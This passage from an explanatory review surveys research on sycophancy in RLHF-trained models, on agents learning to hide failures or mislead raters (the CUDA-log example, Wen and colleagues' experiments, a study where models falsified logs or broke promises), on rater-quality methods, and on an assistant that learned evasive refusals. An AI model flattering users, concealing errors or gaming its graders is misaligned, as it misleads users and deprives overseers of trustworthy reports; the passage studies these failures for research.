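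When the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", however, the three pretrained models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers. The finished assistants abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. In one model family, the tendency to give in was strongest after the model had learned to imitate example answers, and preference training then reduced it. In another, it grew at every stage of training.

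Yang and colleagues found that pretrained models dropped 59–78% of correct answers under pressure, which seems to contradict this, but they used a different kind of pressure, a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals. One of their pretrained models, Llama 3.1, also appears in the other study. There it mostly kept its answers when the user simply objected, but switched about half of them when the user named an alternative, which is close to the 59% that Yang and colleagues measured for it.

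On the test of social sycophancy, the scores of Yang and colleagues' three models rose by 27 to 35 percentage points between pretraining and the end of imitation training. The largest later increase on any test was an 11.7-point rise in agreement with users' opinions, which came from OLMo 3's final stage rather than from preference training. That stage rewarded answers that a program could check and used no direct signal from human preferences.

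Percentage points can understate the effect of preference training on a model that is already very sycophantic. In Tülu 3, preference training raised agreement with users' opinions from 84.8% to 92.0%. This 7-point increase doubles the odds of agreement, and the same change in odds would take a model from 30% to about 47%. The standard account still doesn't fit the results, because in five of the nine comparisons preference training left sycophancy unchanged or reduced it. However, the three models are small, and companies that apply more optimisation pressure or use different preference data could get different results.

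### Warmth and personalisation

Developers may also encourage agreement by training models to have qualities that sound harmless. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

Their own experiment suggests one way this could happen. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. A language model wrote marking criteria for each value without any mention of sycophancy, but some of the criteria still rewarded agreement. Those for social harmony, for example, favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

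The researchers then trained a small Llama model separately on each set of criteria, and on another set that emphasised the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposite. The gap grew steadily, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250 and 3.0 at the end, which is consistent with optimisation amplifying a small bias in the reward. Models trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately in 37.9% of replies, so emphasising the value added only about two points. The researchers had also selected the values to produce an effect. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

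Personalisation can increase sycophancy without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models nearly 3,300 messages written for fictional users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile had little effect, so extra text alone does not explain the result.

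The effect weakened when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. The profile added 3.87 points after about 32,000 tokens of science, mathematics and coding questions, and 1.82 points after a conversation with the same fictional user. That conversation had probably already revealed much of what the profile contained.

Differences between models were larger than the effect of personalisation. Without a profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models, so training still appears to matter a great deal, even where a profile increases such agreement. OpenAI had seen users' stored memories worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad increase. The effect could be smaller in ordinary use, because the fictional profiles were complete and relevant to the message, whereas a real assistant's memory is often sparse or out of date.

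## Models that learn to look right to raters

A rater can easily tell whether an answer agrees with the user, but often can't tell whether the work behind it is sound. A rater judging a software agent may see a short log but none of the files the agent changed, and one judging an answer about a long article may not have time to read the article. Training on these ratings can favour work that looks good over work that is sound.

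In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem mathematically. The rater in their model sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer whichever piece of work has the higher expected value under that belief. The rater weighs all the visible evidence, so the mistakes come from what that evidence leaves out rather than from limited attention.

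### How good the work looks

Let G be the true value of a piece of work and G_obs the value that the rater expects after seeing the visible part. The rater can err in two directions:

overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs)

If a rater values a piece of work at 5 and its true value is 3, the overestimation error is 2 and the underestimation error is 0. Averaged over everything a policy does,

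apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

A standard reward model learns from the rater's choices, so with unlimited comparisons it learns G_obs. Optimisation then finds the policy with the highest apparent value. This assumes that the same work always leaves the same visible evidence.

Lang and colleagues' main theorem concerns cases where the policy that looks best is not the one that is best. Compared with the truly best policy, the one that training selects must show at least one of two faults:

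- **Deceptive inflation:** it raises the average overestimation error, and so looks better than it should.
- **Overjustification:** it lowers the average underestimation error at a cost in true value. In other words, it pays to make a good impression.

The proof follows from the equation above. The selected policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value. Only the two error terms can account for this difference, so the selected policy must have higher overestimation or lower underestimation. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality in which the policy's gain from the rater's misjudgment is at least as large as its loss in true value.

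Overjustification is the less familiar fault. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with a supervisor going through last week's work. The supervisor ends up better informed, but the two have no time left to plan what comes next.

The theorem doesn't require the model to intend to deceive anyone. It also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO).

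### An installation that fails silently

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming Nvidia's chips. Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1, a working copy of CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, but hiding a failure subtracts a further r because the rater dislikes concealment.

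The rater sees only the log. If it contains nothing about CUDA, the agent either stopped after the drivers or tried, failed and hid the failure. Let h be the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure. The agent's incentive then follows in three steps:

1. A visible failure has a value of 1 − 5 = −4, and the rater judges it correctly.
2. A silent log looks worth 1 if the agent stopped and −4 − r if it hid a failure. The average under the rater's belief is 1 − h(5 + r).
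3. Hiding a failure pays if 1 − h(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means

h < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the policy hides failures unless the rater's suspicion exceeds 83%. A rater with 50% suspicion values the silent log at −2, two points above the visible failure, and so prefers it 88% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula, even though the hidden failure is actually worth −5. If raters disliked concealment much more, with r = 20, suspicion just over 20% would deter the policy from hiding failures.

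But more suspicion does not always lead to the right behaviour. The table shows each option's value for r = 1. For each chance of success, the option with the highest value in each column is in bold.

| Chance that CUDA installs | After the drivers, the agent... | True value | Apparent value, h = 50% | Apparent value, h = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | tries, with errors visible | **3.5** | 3.5 | **3.5** |
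| 50% | tries, with errors hidden | 3 | **4.5** | 3.3 |
| 10% | stops | **1** | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | tries, with errors visible | −2.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| 10% | tries, with errors hidden | −3.4 | **−0.7** | −2.9 |

When CUDA has a 50% chance of installing, training with a very suspicious rater produces the right policy, while training with a moderately suspicious one produces an agent that hides errors. When the chance is only 10%, the agent should stop. Feedback from the moderately suspicious rater still teaches it to hide errors, and feedback from the very suspicious rater teaches it to attempt the installation with any errors visible, because stopping would look like hiding a failure. This is overjustification, and it lowers true value by 3.5 points. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to the right policy.

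In a second example, an agent is asked to install the Python library NumPy, and a successful installation logs no message. If the rater is trusting, the agent learns to skip the installation, because the rater will assume that it succeeded. Training with a suspicious rater instead produces an agent that fills the log with detail the rater would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues also trained reward models on the choices of a simulated rater. The policies switched behaviour where the theory predicted, except in four settings of the NumPy example. This confirms the mathematics but is not evidence of how real people read logs.

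### When knowing the rater's beliefs helps

A developer who knew what a rater believed could correct for the rater's mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developer knows these raters believed they saw a grasp, the developer can treat their approval as good evidence that grasping is valuable and reward real grasps in training.

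Lang and colleagues prove that even if the developer knows exactly what the rater believes, some errors in the learned values can remain however many comparisons the developer collects. This is because a change in the values doesn't affect the rater's choices if it averages to zero under every belief the rater might form.

The CUDA example has this problem because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the rater considers the two cases equally likely, and success is truly worth 10 in both. The rater would make the same choices if success were worth 0 with errors visible and 20 with errors suppressed. A reward model that learned these incorrect values would train the agent to suppress errors.

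The NumPy example has no such ambiguity, because the other comparisons determine the missing values. When Lang and colleagues built the simulated rater's beliefs into the training, it found the best policy in both NumPy tests. In the CUDA example, the resulting policy still hid errors in one test, and training found the best policy in the other, which they attribute to luck. They also prove that without this ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values.

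Applying this to real raters is much harder, because nobody can list a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré propose modelling beliefs about features of the work instead, such as whether a proof is correct. In their theory, the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about different observations vary enough to separate all the combinations of features that can occur. The developer needs only a model flexible enough to represent these beliefs, rather than an exact one. They suggest building it from a language model's internal representations, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

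A rater who knew exactly how often the policy hid failures, and reasoned perfectly from that, would value its work correctly on average. Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic. Training also keeps changing the policy, so the rater's knowledge would go out of date.

### An experiment with human raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to detect. They trained models on two tasks whose answers they could check, then compared raters' judgments of each model before and after RLHF.

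| | Reading questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| The model's task | Choose between two answers about a long passage and argue for the choice | Write a Python program that solves a problem |
| Standard of correctness | The answer chosen by several readers with no time limit | Passing every test, 34 on average |
| Model | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | DeepSeek-Coder, 7 billion parameters |
| Raters | 35 native English speakers from Upwork | 10 students with experience in Python |
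| Time limit | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Pay per judgment | $3 if correct, $1.50 otherwise | $1 to $9, depending on correctness and confidence |

The experiments on the reading task used two reward models in separate runs. One was specific to the task and trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar questions. The other was general and trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they simulated one. Raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' judgments, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with raters' judgments.

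The researchers hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for programming, gave them practice, and dropped those who were careless, agreed blindly with the model or appeared to use ChatGPT. The remaining raters judged answers to 250 questions per task. They did not know which version of the model had written an answer, and they never saw the same question twice. The reading raters could read the passage, and the programming raters could write tests and run the code.

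### Higher approval, no better answers

RLHF raised raters' approval in all three runs but hardly changed how often the models were correct. Raters judged answers less accurately and accepted many more wrong ones.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
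| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The 58.5% error rate is worse than guessing, so a developer who collected a second round of labels from these raters would get more wrong judgments than right ones.

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from the trained model failing on different questions. The sample contained about 100 such questions per run. If each answer had one rating, each increase is uncertain by roughly 13 points either way, which is less than even the smallest increase, 18.3 points. Most raters in each run made more errors on the trained model's work (nine of ten in the programming run, and 71% and 76% in the two reading runs).

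Raters' comments suggest that, after training, the reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with more plausible evidence, some of it invented. They also suggest that the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests raters tended to try. One detection method had identified another model's deliberately flawed programs almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on this model's programs.

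As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward and had raters judge 160 of the questions. The models became more accurate, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than before. This is good evidence that flaws in the original rewards caused the effect, rather than reinforcement learning alone.

### Whether the raters tried less hard

Raters judged the trained models' answers less accurately, but Wen and colleagues found no sign that this was because the raters put in less effort. On programs, raters spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's work and 540 seconds on the earlier version's. They also wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones, for the trained model's programs. On reading questions, they used the full three minutes for both versions.

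The programming figures are the more informative of the two, because when everyone uses all the available time, the time spent can't show whether some answers needed more work. But together with pay that rewarded accuracy, the figures make laziness a poor explanation for the decline. The raters worked about as hard as before, or harder, and were still wrong more often.

Low rater effort is a separate problem from model mistakes that are hard to find. A developer can reduce low effort by paying for accuracy or dropping careless raters. Wen and colleagues did both, but the remaining raters still missed the model's mistakes, which had become harder to find. The short time limits may also have contributed, because even a diligent rater can't thoroughly check a 5,000-token passage in three minutes. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limits or compare raters of different ability, so the experiment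 doesn't show whether experts given an hour would have made the same mistakes.

### What the models could not see

The most serious challenge comes from *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), which examined the study's code and found that the models were trained without information they needed.

In the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but not the passage, so they could assess whether an argument sounded convincing but not whether it was true. The policy saw only the opening of each passage, because the code cut passages to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as insufficient to answer the question. When they repeated the original training,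 the policy learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts. They also had it reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%.

To find out which change mattered, they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the passage again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage explains most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline also depended on the older model or its prompts.

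Wen and colleagues told them that the reward models' flaws were part of the design, because real raters also work with limited information. This defence is reasonable for the reward model, since a hurried rater who can't read the passage is much like the rater in Lang and colleagues' theory, who sees only part of the evidence. It is weaker for the policy, because shortening the text it is given doesn't imitate any human limitation. The shortening prevents the policy from finding the right answer, which leaves persuasion as the main way to earn reward. The original paper presented its training as a standard RLHF process and did not discuss these restrictions.

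The restrictions may not have prevented all real improvement. In the control run, which rewarded true correctness, the reading model became more accurate, presumably with the same shortened passages.

The critique by Chandna and colleagues also has limits. They retrained the reading model with the general reward but did not retrain the programming model, and they had no people judge the results. The reading model's accuracy rose to 72%, but nobody measured whether its remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. About a third of the programming problems were too long for the policy's input limit, and programs could be no longer than 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. This could explain some of the loss of readability, but it affected far fewer examples than the shortened passages did.

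The human results are still good evidence that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing when the reward can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback. They doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers use hired raters.

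### Evidence from newer models

Later experiments support parts of the account, though they don't measure human raters' accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several AI models judged another model's solutions to grade-school maths problems. The solver's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the evaluators' combined score kept rising. The solver had learned patterns of reasoning that most evaluators endorsed even when the solution was wrong. Adding evaluators did not prevent this, because they shared weaknesses.

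*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested how much a model's honesty depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers compared an early and a late version of a model from the same reinforcement learning run. They gave some copies the belief that the grader rewarded completing the task while leadership demanded honesty, and gave others the reverse. The late version broke an explicit promise in 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much more often when it believed the grader rewarded completion. The early version behaved much the same under both beliefs. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify a log.

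This resembles the installation example, where an agent can gain from a misleading log. However, the researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader, not what a person could observe. The result shows that later training made honesty depend more on the expected reward, but it doesn't show that people would have missed the lies.

Li and colleagues studied agents with 4 to 8 billion parameters on role-playing, web search and shopping tasks. They report several forms of deceptive behaviour, which they attribute to evaluation based mainly on the outcome rather than on how the agent reached it. They regard reliable oversight of more capable agents as an open problem. Their agents are about the same size as the models in Wen and colleagues' study, so the work extends the concern to new tasks but not to frontier models.

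The incentive to look right is well established in theory, and several experiments show models responding to it. It is still uncertain how much this affects human raters in a well-built training process. Measuring the effect would require a current model and a reward model that are both given the full task, with labels from raters working under normal time limits. New raters, including experts, would then judge wrong answers from before and after training under different time limits. If only hurried raters missed the trained model's mistakes, longer checks would largely solve the problem. If experts with plenty of time also missed them, developers would need a way to show raters evidence that they can't find on their own.

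## Getting more careful labels from people

Evidence is of little use to a rater who doesn't look at it, and a company that buys comparisons can't see how hard anyone looked. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal (here the company) pays for effort that only the agent (the rater) can observe. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues apply the theory to preference raters. The company offers a contract, and the rater then chooses η, the share of comparisons to judge carefully, and guesses on the rest. The rater maximises

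value of the pay − cost of effort at level η

and the company maximises

value of labels of quality η − pay

The rater will refuse a contract that is worse than their other work options. If the company could observe η, it would pay for the level it wanted. In practice it can only tie pay to the n labels it checks, so the quality of the checks limits how well the contract works.

### Checking against an expert or against the same rater

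Suppose a careful rater and an expert each pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, so they agree on 68% of comparisons. If the rater instead guesses on a fifth of the comparisons, agreement falls to about 64%. The expert would have to check about 1,900 comparisons to tell a careful rater from one who guesses this often, with a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other. On three real datasets, Liu and colleagues estimate that even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 comparisons. If a rater labels 1,000 comparisons a week, the expert would be redoing much of the work, and the company might as well hire experts to do the labelling.

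They recommend repeating some comparisons instead to see whether the rater makes the same choice. If a careful rater makes the same choice 95% of the time, one who guesses on a fifth of the comparisons does so 86% of the time, and about 110 repeats are enough to tell them apart. This assumes that careful raters disagree with one another but rarely change their own choices. If each careful rater has an 80% chance of choosing the better answer on every attempt, their repeated choices match only 68% of the time, and repeating comparisons loses its advantage over using an expert.

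Liu and colleagues also compare a bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with the score. The bonus is simple, but when the company checks many labels, a rater who is comfortably above the threshold is almost certain to pass, and so can ease off until the work is only just good enough. With n checked labels, the company's loss from not seeing effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and to 1/n under the rising pay. Going from 100 to 400 checked labels therefore removes a little over half of the loss under the bonus and three-quarters under the rising pay. These results are for large n, and they don't show which contract is better when the company checks only a few dozen labels.

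### Test questions with known answers

Many crowdsourcing projects mix in golden questions, whose answers the company already knows. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives two requirements for a good one. The answer must be certain, because even a careful rater can get a 50–50 question wrong. The question must also look like all the others, or raters will make an effort only on the golden questions. To find such questions, Liu, Cai and colleagues take the comparisons on which a reward model is most confident, and suggest that experts then screen them. On most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model agreed with more than 90% of the existing labels for the tenth of comparisons on which it was most confident.

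They tested the idea on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person made nine comparisons, choosing the safer of two answers each time. Two of the comparisons were golden questions, and participants who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. Half of the participants saw disguised golden questions, while the other half saw the same two questions with an instruction such as "Please select Response 1", a common attention check in surveys.

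| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven, raters who passed | Raters who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated good raters from poor ones somewhat better, but with 45 people in each condition, the difference could be due to chance. Everyone worked for a bonus, so the trial can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. The other seven comparisons also had fairly clear answers, so it's unclear how well golden questions predict performance on difficult comparisons.

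Golden questions catch raters who don't read the answers. They are less likely to catch someone who reads carefully but misses subtle errors, because the questions whose correct label is most certain tend to be the easiest.

### Scoring raters against one another

Companies can also score raters without knowing the correct labels. The simplest score is how often a rater agrees with the others, but this is easy to exploit. If 90% of the correct labels are "safe", a rater who always clicks "safe" will agree with careful colleagues most of the time.

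Peer prediction, a family of methods from economics and computer science, corrects for this. One version, known as correlated agreement, works as follows when there are two possible labels:

1. Pick a question that two raters both answered, and add a point if they gave the same label.
2. Pick a different question for each rater, and subtract a point if those labels match.
3. Average over many such picks.

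A rater who always clicks "safe" scores zero, because their answers match a colleague's equally often whether the two are answering the same question or different ones. Two careful raters who each pick the better answer 80% of the time match on 68% of shared questions and 50% of different ones, so their score is 0.18, the difference between the two rates.

The method rewards agreement between raters whatever its cause, so it also rewards a bias that most of them share. Suppose ten raters compare pairs of answers in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user, who is right half the time. Nine of the raters choose the agreeing answer 95% of the time regardless of its merits, a far stronger bias than any in real data. The tenth chooses the better answer 80% of the time.

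| Check | The careful rater | A rater who sides with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the other nine | 50% | 86% |
| Peer-prediction score | 0 | 0.36 |
| Same choice when a question is repeated | 68% | 90% |
| Golden questions where the user is right | 80% | 95% |
| Golden questions where the user is wrong | 80% | 5% |

A company that paid by any of the first four measures would pay the careful rater least. Only golden questions in which the user is mistaken expose the bias, and the company has to include them deliberately. A reward model trained on these raters' labels would not help find such questions, because it would score the wrong answer as correct with high confidence.

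### Raters who copy a chatbot

Raters who consult the same chatbot may also agree only because they copied its answers. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts peer prediction to this case. The company has a chatbot label the questions too, groups them by its label, and calculates the usual score within each group. Among questions where the chatbot prefers answer A, two raters who copy it both say A nearly every time. They match as often on different questions as on the same one, so copying earns them almost nothing. Careful raters still earn points when they agree about something that the chatbot's label doesn't predict.

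Zhang and colleagues tested this on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, with labels from ordinary raters and experts. They replaced some of the raters with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. They then measured how often a real rater scored higher than a cheat, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The new method reached 85%, compared with 70% for ordinary peer prediction and 65% for simple agreement. In the worst tenth of the simulations, the older methods fell below 50%, meaning they usually ranked cheats above honest raters, while the new one stayed at about 77%.

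These figures depend on the company using the same chatbot as the cheats. When it used a different one, copied labels kept more of their agreement with human labels. The simulated cheats were also unsophisticated, and the researchers expect that someone who judges a question before blending in the chatbot's view would be much harder to catch.

The same mathematics works without a chatbot if a company sorts comparisons by which answer agrees with the user. In the ten-rater example, the nine biased raters would then score zero, because their choices have nothing in common beyond that cue. The careful rater would also score zero, because there are no other careful raters, so the method needs a reasonable number of them. The method also works only for a bias the company has already thought of.

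### Ordinary users as raters

Chatbot users who compare answers to their own questions often know the subject better than hired raters. But they aren't paid to be careful, and a company can't insert golden questions into their conversations or ask them to judge the same answers again.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose to generate the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user who pays attention a fraction η of the time prefers it with probability

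1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

With μ at 74%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, one who pays attention half the time picks it 62% of the time, and one who clicks at random picks it 50% of the time. The company has to estimate μ separately, for example from a few dozen expert labels. Otherwise a 60% rate could mean full attention to two similar models or very little attention to two very different ones. The company also needs many comparisons from each user, because even after 50, a fully attentive user's rate is still uncertain by about 12 points either way.

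Cai and Li tested the filter on 400 simulated users, using a reward model to represent perfect attention. They removed the 20% of users who seemed least attentive and trained a model on the remaining labels. Its win rate against the untrained model rose by one to six percentage points, depending on the dataset and the mix of users. When both answers came from the same model, filtering made no difference.

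The formula treats every departure from μ as random clicking, but real users may depart from it for other reasons. If the stronger model also flatters more, a user who likes flattery will look exceptionally attentive, and the filter will keep their labels. If Shapira and colleagues are right that people favour agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts, this is the kind of data that most needs a check for agreement bias, and the filter doesn't provide one.

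### Changing the task

Companies can also make careful judgment easier, for example by asking about accuracy and style separately so that a pleasant tone can't make up for a mistake. Raters in *Safe RLHF* agreed more often when questions were separate. But one quality can still affect how people rate another, as when crowdworkers in a study by Hosking and colleagues also gave irrelevant answers lower ratings for accuracy.

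Raters who did not write the prompt should be less likely to reward a response for agreeing with their own views, but no less likely to reward it for being polite to the user. Longer time limits help if raters would use the extra time and know what to look for.

Giving raters sources to check has better evidence behind it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people on Prolific judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this work. The main results come from 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and did worse than the raters.

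Unassisted raters were right 69.3% of the time. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, and this was the only one of nine forms of help that raised accuracy significantly. They did better than unassisted raters when the fact-checker's verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did better still when the verdict was right, at 86%, but significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

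Practice mattered more than any of this help. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first round, though some weaker raters may have dropped out in between. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than they were with no help. A company that introduces an aid for new raters should therefore keep testing whether experienced raters do better without it.

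Prompting people to think harder has a weaker record. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people scrutinise AI-written plans and drafts. People prompted to examine the AI's assumptions were the most accurate at judging whether the work contained errors. They did significantly better than people given "what if" questions, but not significantly better than people given no prompt.

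### AI critics

A critic is a language model that points out possible mistakes in an answer and leaves the judgment to a person. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained one on summaries of stories and articles (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Raters who saw its critiques found about 50% more flaws than raters working alone, and most of the extra flaws were ones the critic had pointed out. When people had written a summary to mislead, raters with critiques found the planted flaw 50% more often.

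Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. But models could often tell that an answer was flawed without being able to explain how, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap between detecting and explaining flaws closes as models grow. A critic may therefore fail to mention a flaw even when it has the information to detect it.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied the idea to the kind of code that OpenAI's raters were judging. Training a critic on raters' approval risks producing critiques that are persuasive but wrong, so the researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. The contractors then rated critiques of the same code, knowing at least one bug that a good critique should mention. CriticGPT, the model trained on these ratings, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than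 experienced contractors, who spent a median of 50 minutes on each review.

CriticGPT's critiques also contained many more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people's did. Making it list more problems increased the number of both real bugs and false alarms. When contractors edited its critiques, the resulting reviews had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's alone and were about as thorough. The researchers don't know which balance is best for RLHF, because finding out would require collecting data and training a model at each setting.

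"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly unrelated to code, that a rater had already called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in an answer, a second person who reviewed it with the critique found a serious fault 24% of the time. Second raters working without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison overstates how much the critiques helped people notice faults, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and these were probably worse to begin with. Some reviewers may also have accepted the critique without checking it.

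### Relying on the AI too much

Studies of other kinds of AI help suggest that people do often accept the AI's answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people difficult questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, along with its two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, so people with its help beat it by less than one question out of 122. They improved by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it got wrong.

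They also tried splitting each question into parts and sending people only the parts the model was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve deception detection. They suggest that the parts covered what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive. Sycophancy may be hard to divide up for the same reason, since each sentence of a flattering answer can be true.

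Expertise helps labelers somewhat when an AI gives them a wrong label. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested labels for tutoring decisions, 75.5% of Prolific participants' answers were wrong in such cases, compared with 66.0% of experienced tutors' answers. Both groups did better on these questions without the AI. Attitudes toward AI also matter. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports that people with a low opinion of AI checked its labels more accurately because they left fewer errors uncorrected, although they also changed more labels that were already right.

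If raters relied too much on a critic, they would all tend to repeat its mistakes, making the errors in their labels systematic. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones. They did not test whether a policy trained on critic-assisted labels is better than one trained on ordinary labels.

### Costs and coverage

The table compares the methods for a rater who labels 1,000 comparisons.

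| Method | Extra work | Low effort | Agreement bias | Flaws a careful rater misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert checks | Hundreds of expert judgments | Yes | If the expert doesn't share it | If the expert finds them |
| Repeated questions | About 100 labels | Random clicking only | No | No |
| Golden questions | A few dozen to 100 questions | Yes | If some users are mistaken | Only flaws already known |
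| Peer prediction | A second rater, plus chatbot labels to catch copying | Yes, unless raters share a shortcut | Only if sorted by agreement | No |
| Quoted sources | A search for each claim | Makes checking easier | On factual claims, perhaps | Some |
| AI critic | A critique of each answer, which the rater must verify | Makes checking easier | Untested in these trials | Some |

Golden questions are the most cost-effective guard against low effort. They cost little and can also reveal a shared bias if the company designs them to. Checking facts properly is much more expensive. In the first round of the fact-checking study, raters checked about 25 sentences an hour. At that speed, comparing two ten-sentence answers would take 48 minutes.

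Agreement bias is harder to address in advice and opinion, because there may be no fact to look up and no certain answer to put in a golden question. A company could still write cases in which most people would say the user is clearly in the wrong, and check whether raters prefer the answer that says so.

Critic models have the strongest evidence for catching flaws that careful raters miss. CriticGPT found bugs that paid reviewers had missed after most of an hour. However, people had inserted those bugs into short pieces of code, and a model's own mistakes may differ, especially if training has favoured mistakes that are hard to spot. But planting flaws lets a company measure how many its raters miss, with and without a critic, which it can't learn from ordinary comparisons.

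## AI judges in place of human raters

An AI critic leaves the choice between two answers to a person, but developers can also let a language model choose. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced this kind of training at Anthropic, partly because crowdworkers in an earlier project had made the systematic error of rewarding evasive replies to harmful requests. The assistant in that project learned to refuse controversial questions and sometimes stayed evasive for the rest of the conversation.

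### From written principles to a reward

Bai and colleagues wrote a short list of principles for harmless behaviour. A helpful assistant first criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers in line with the principles, and a model learned to imitate the rewritten answers. Reinforcement learning then took four steps:

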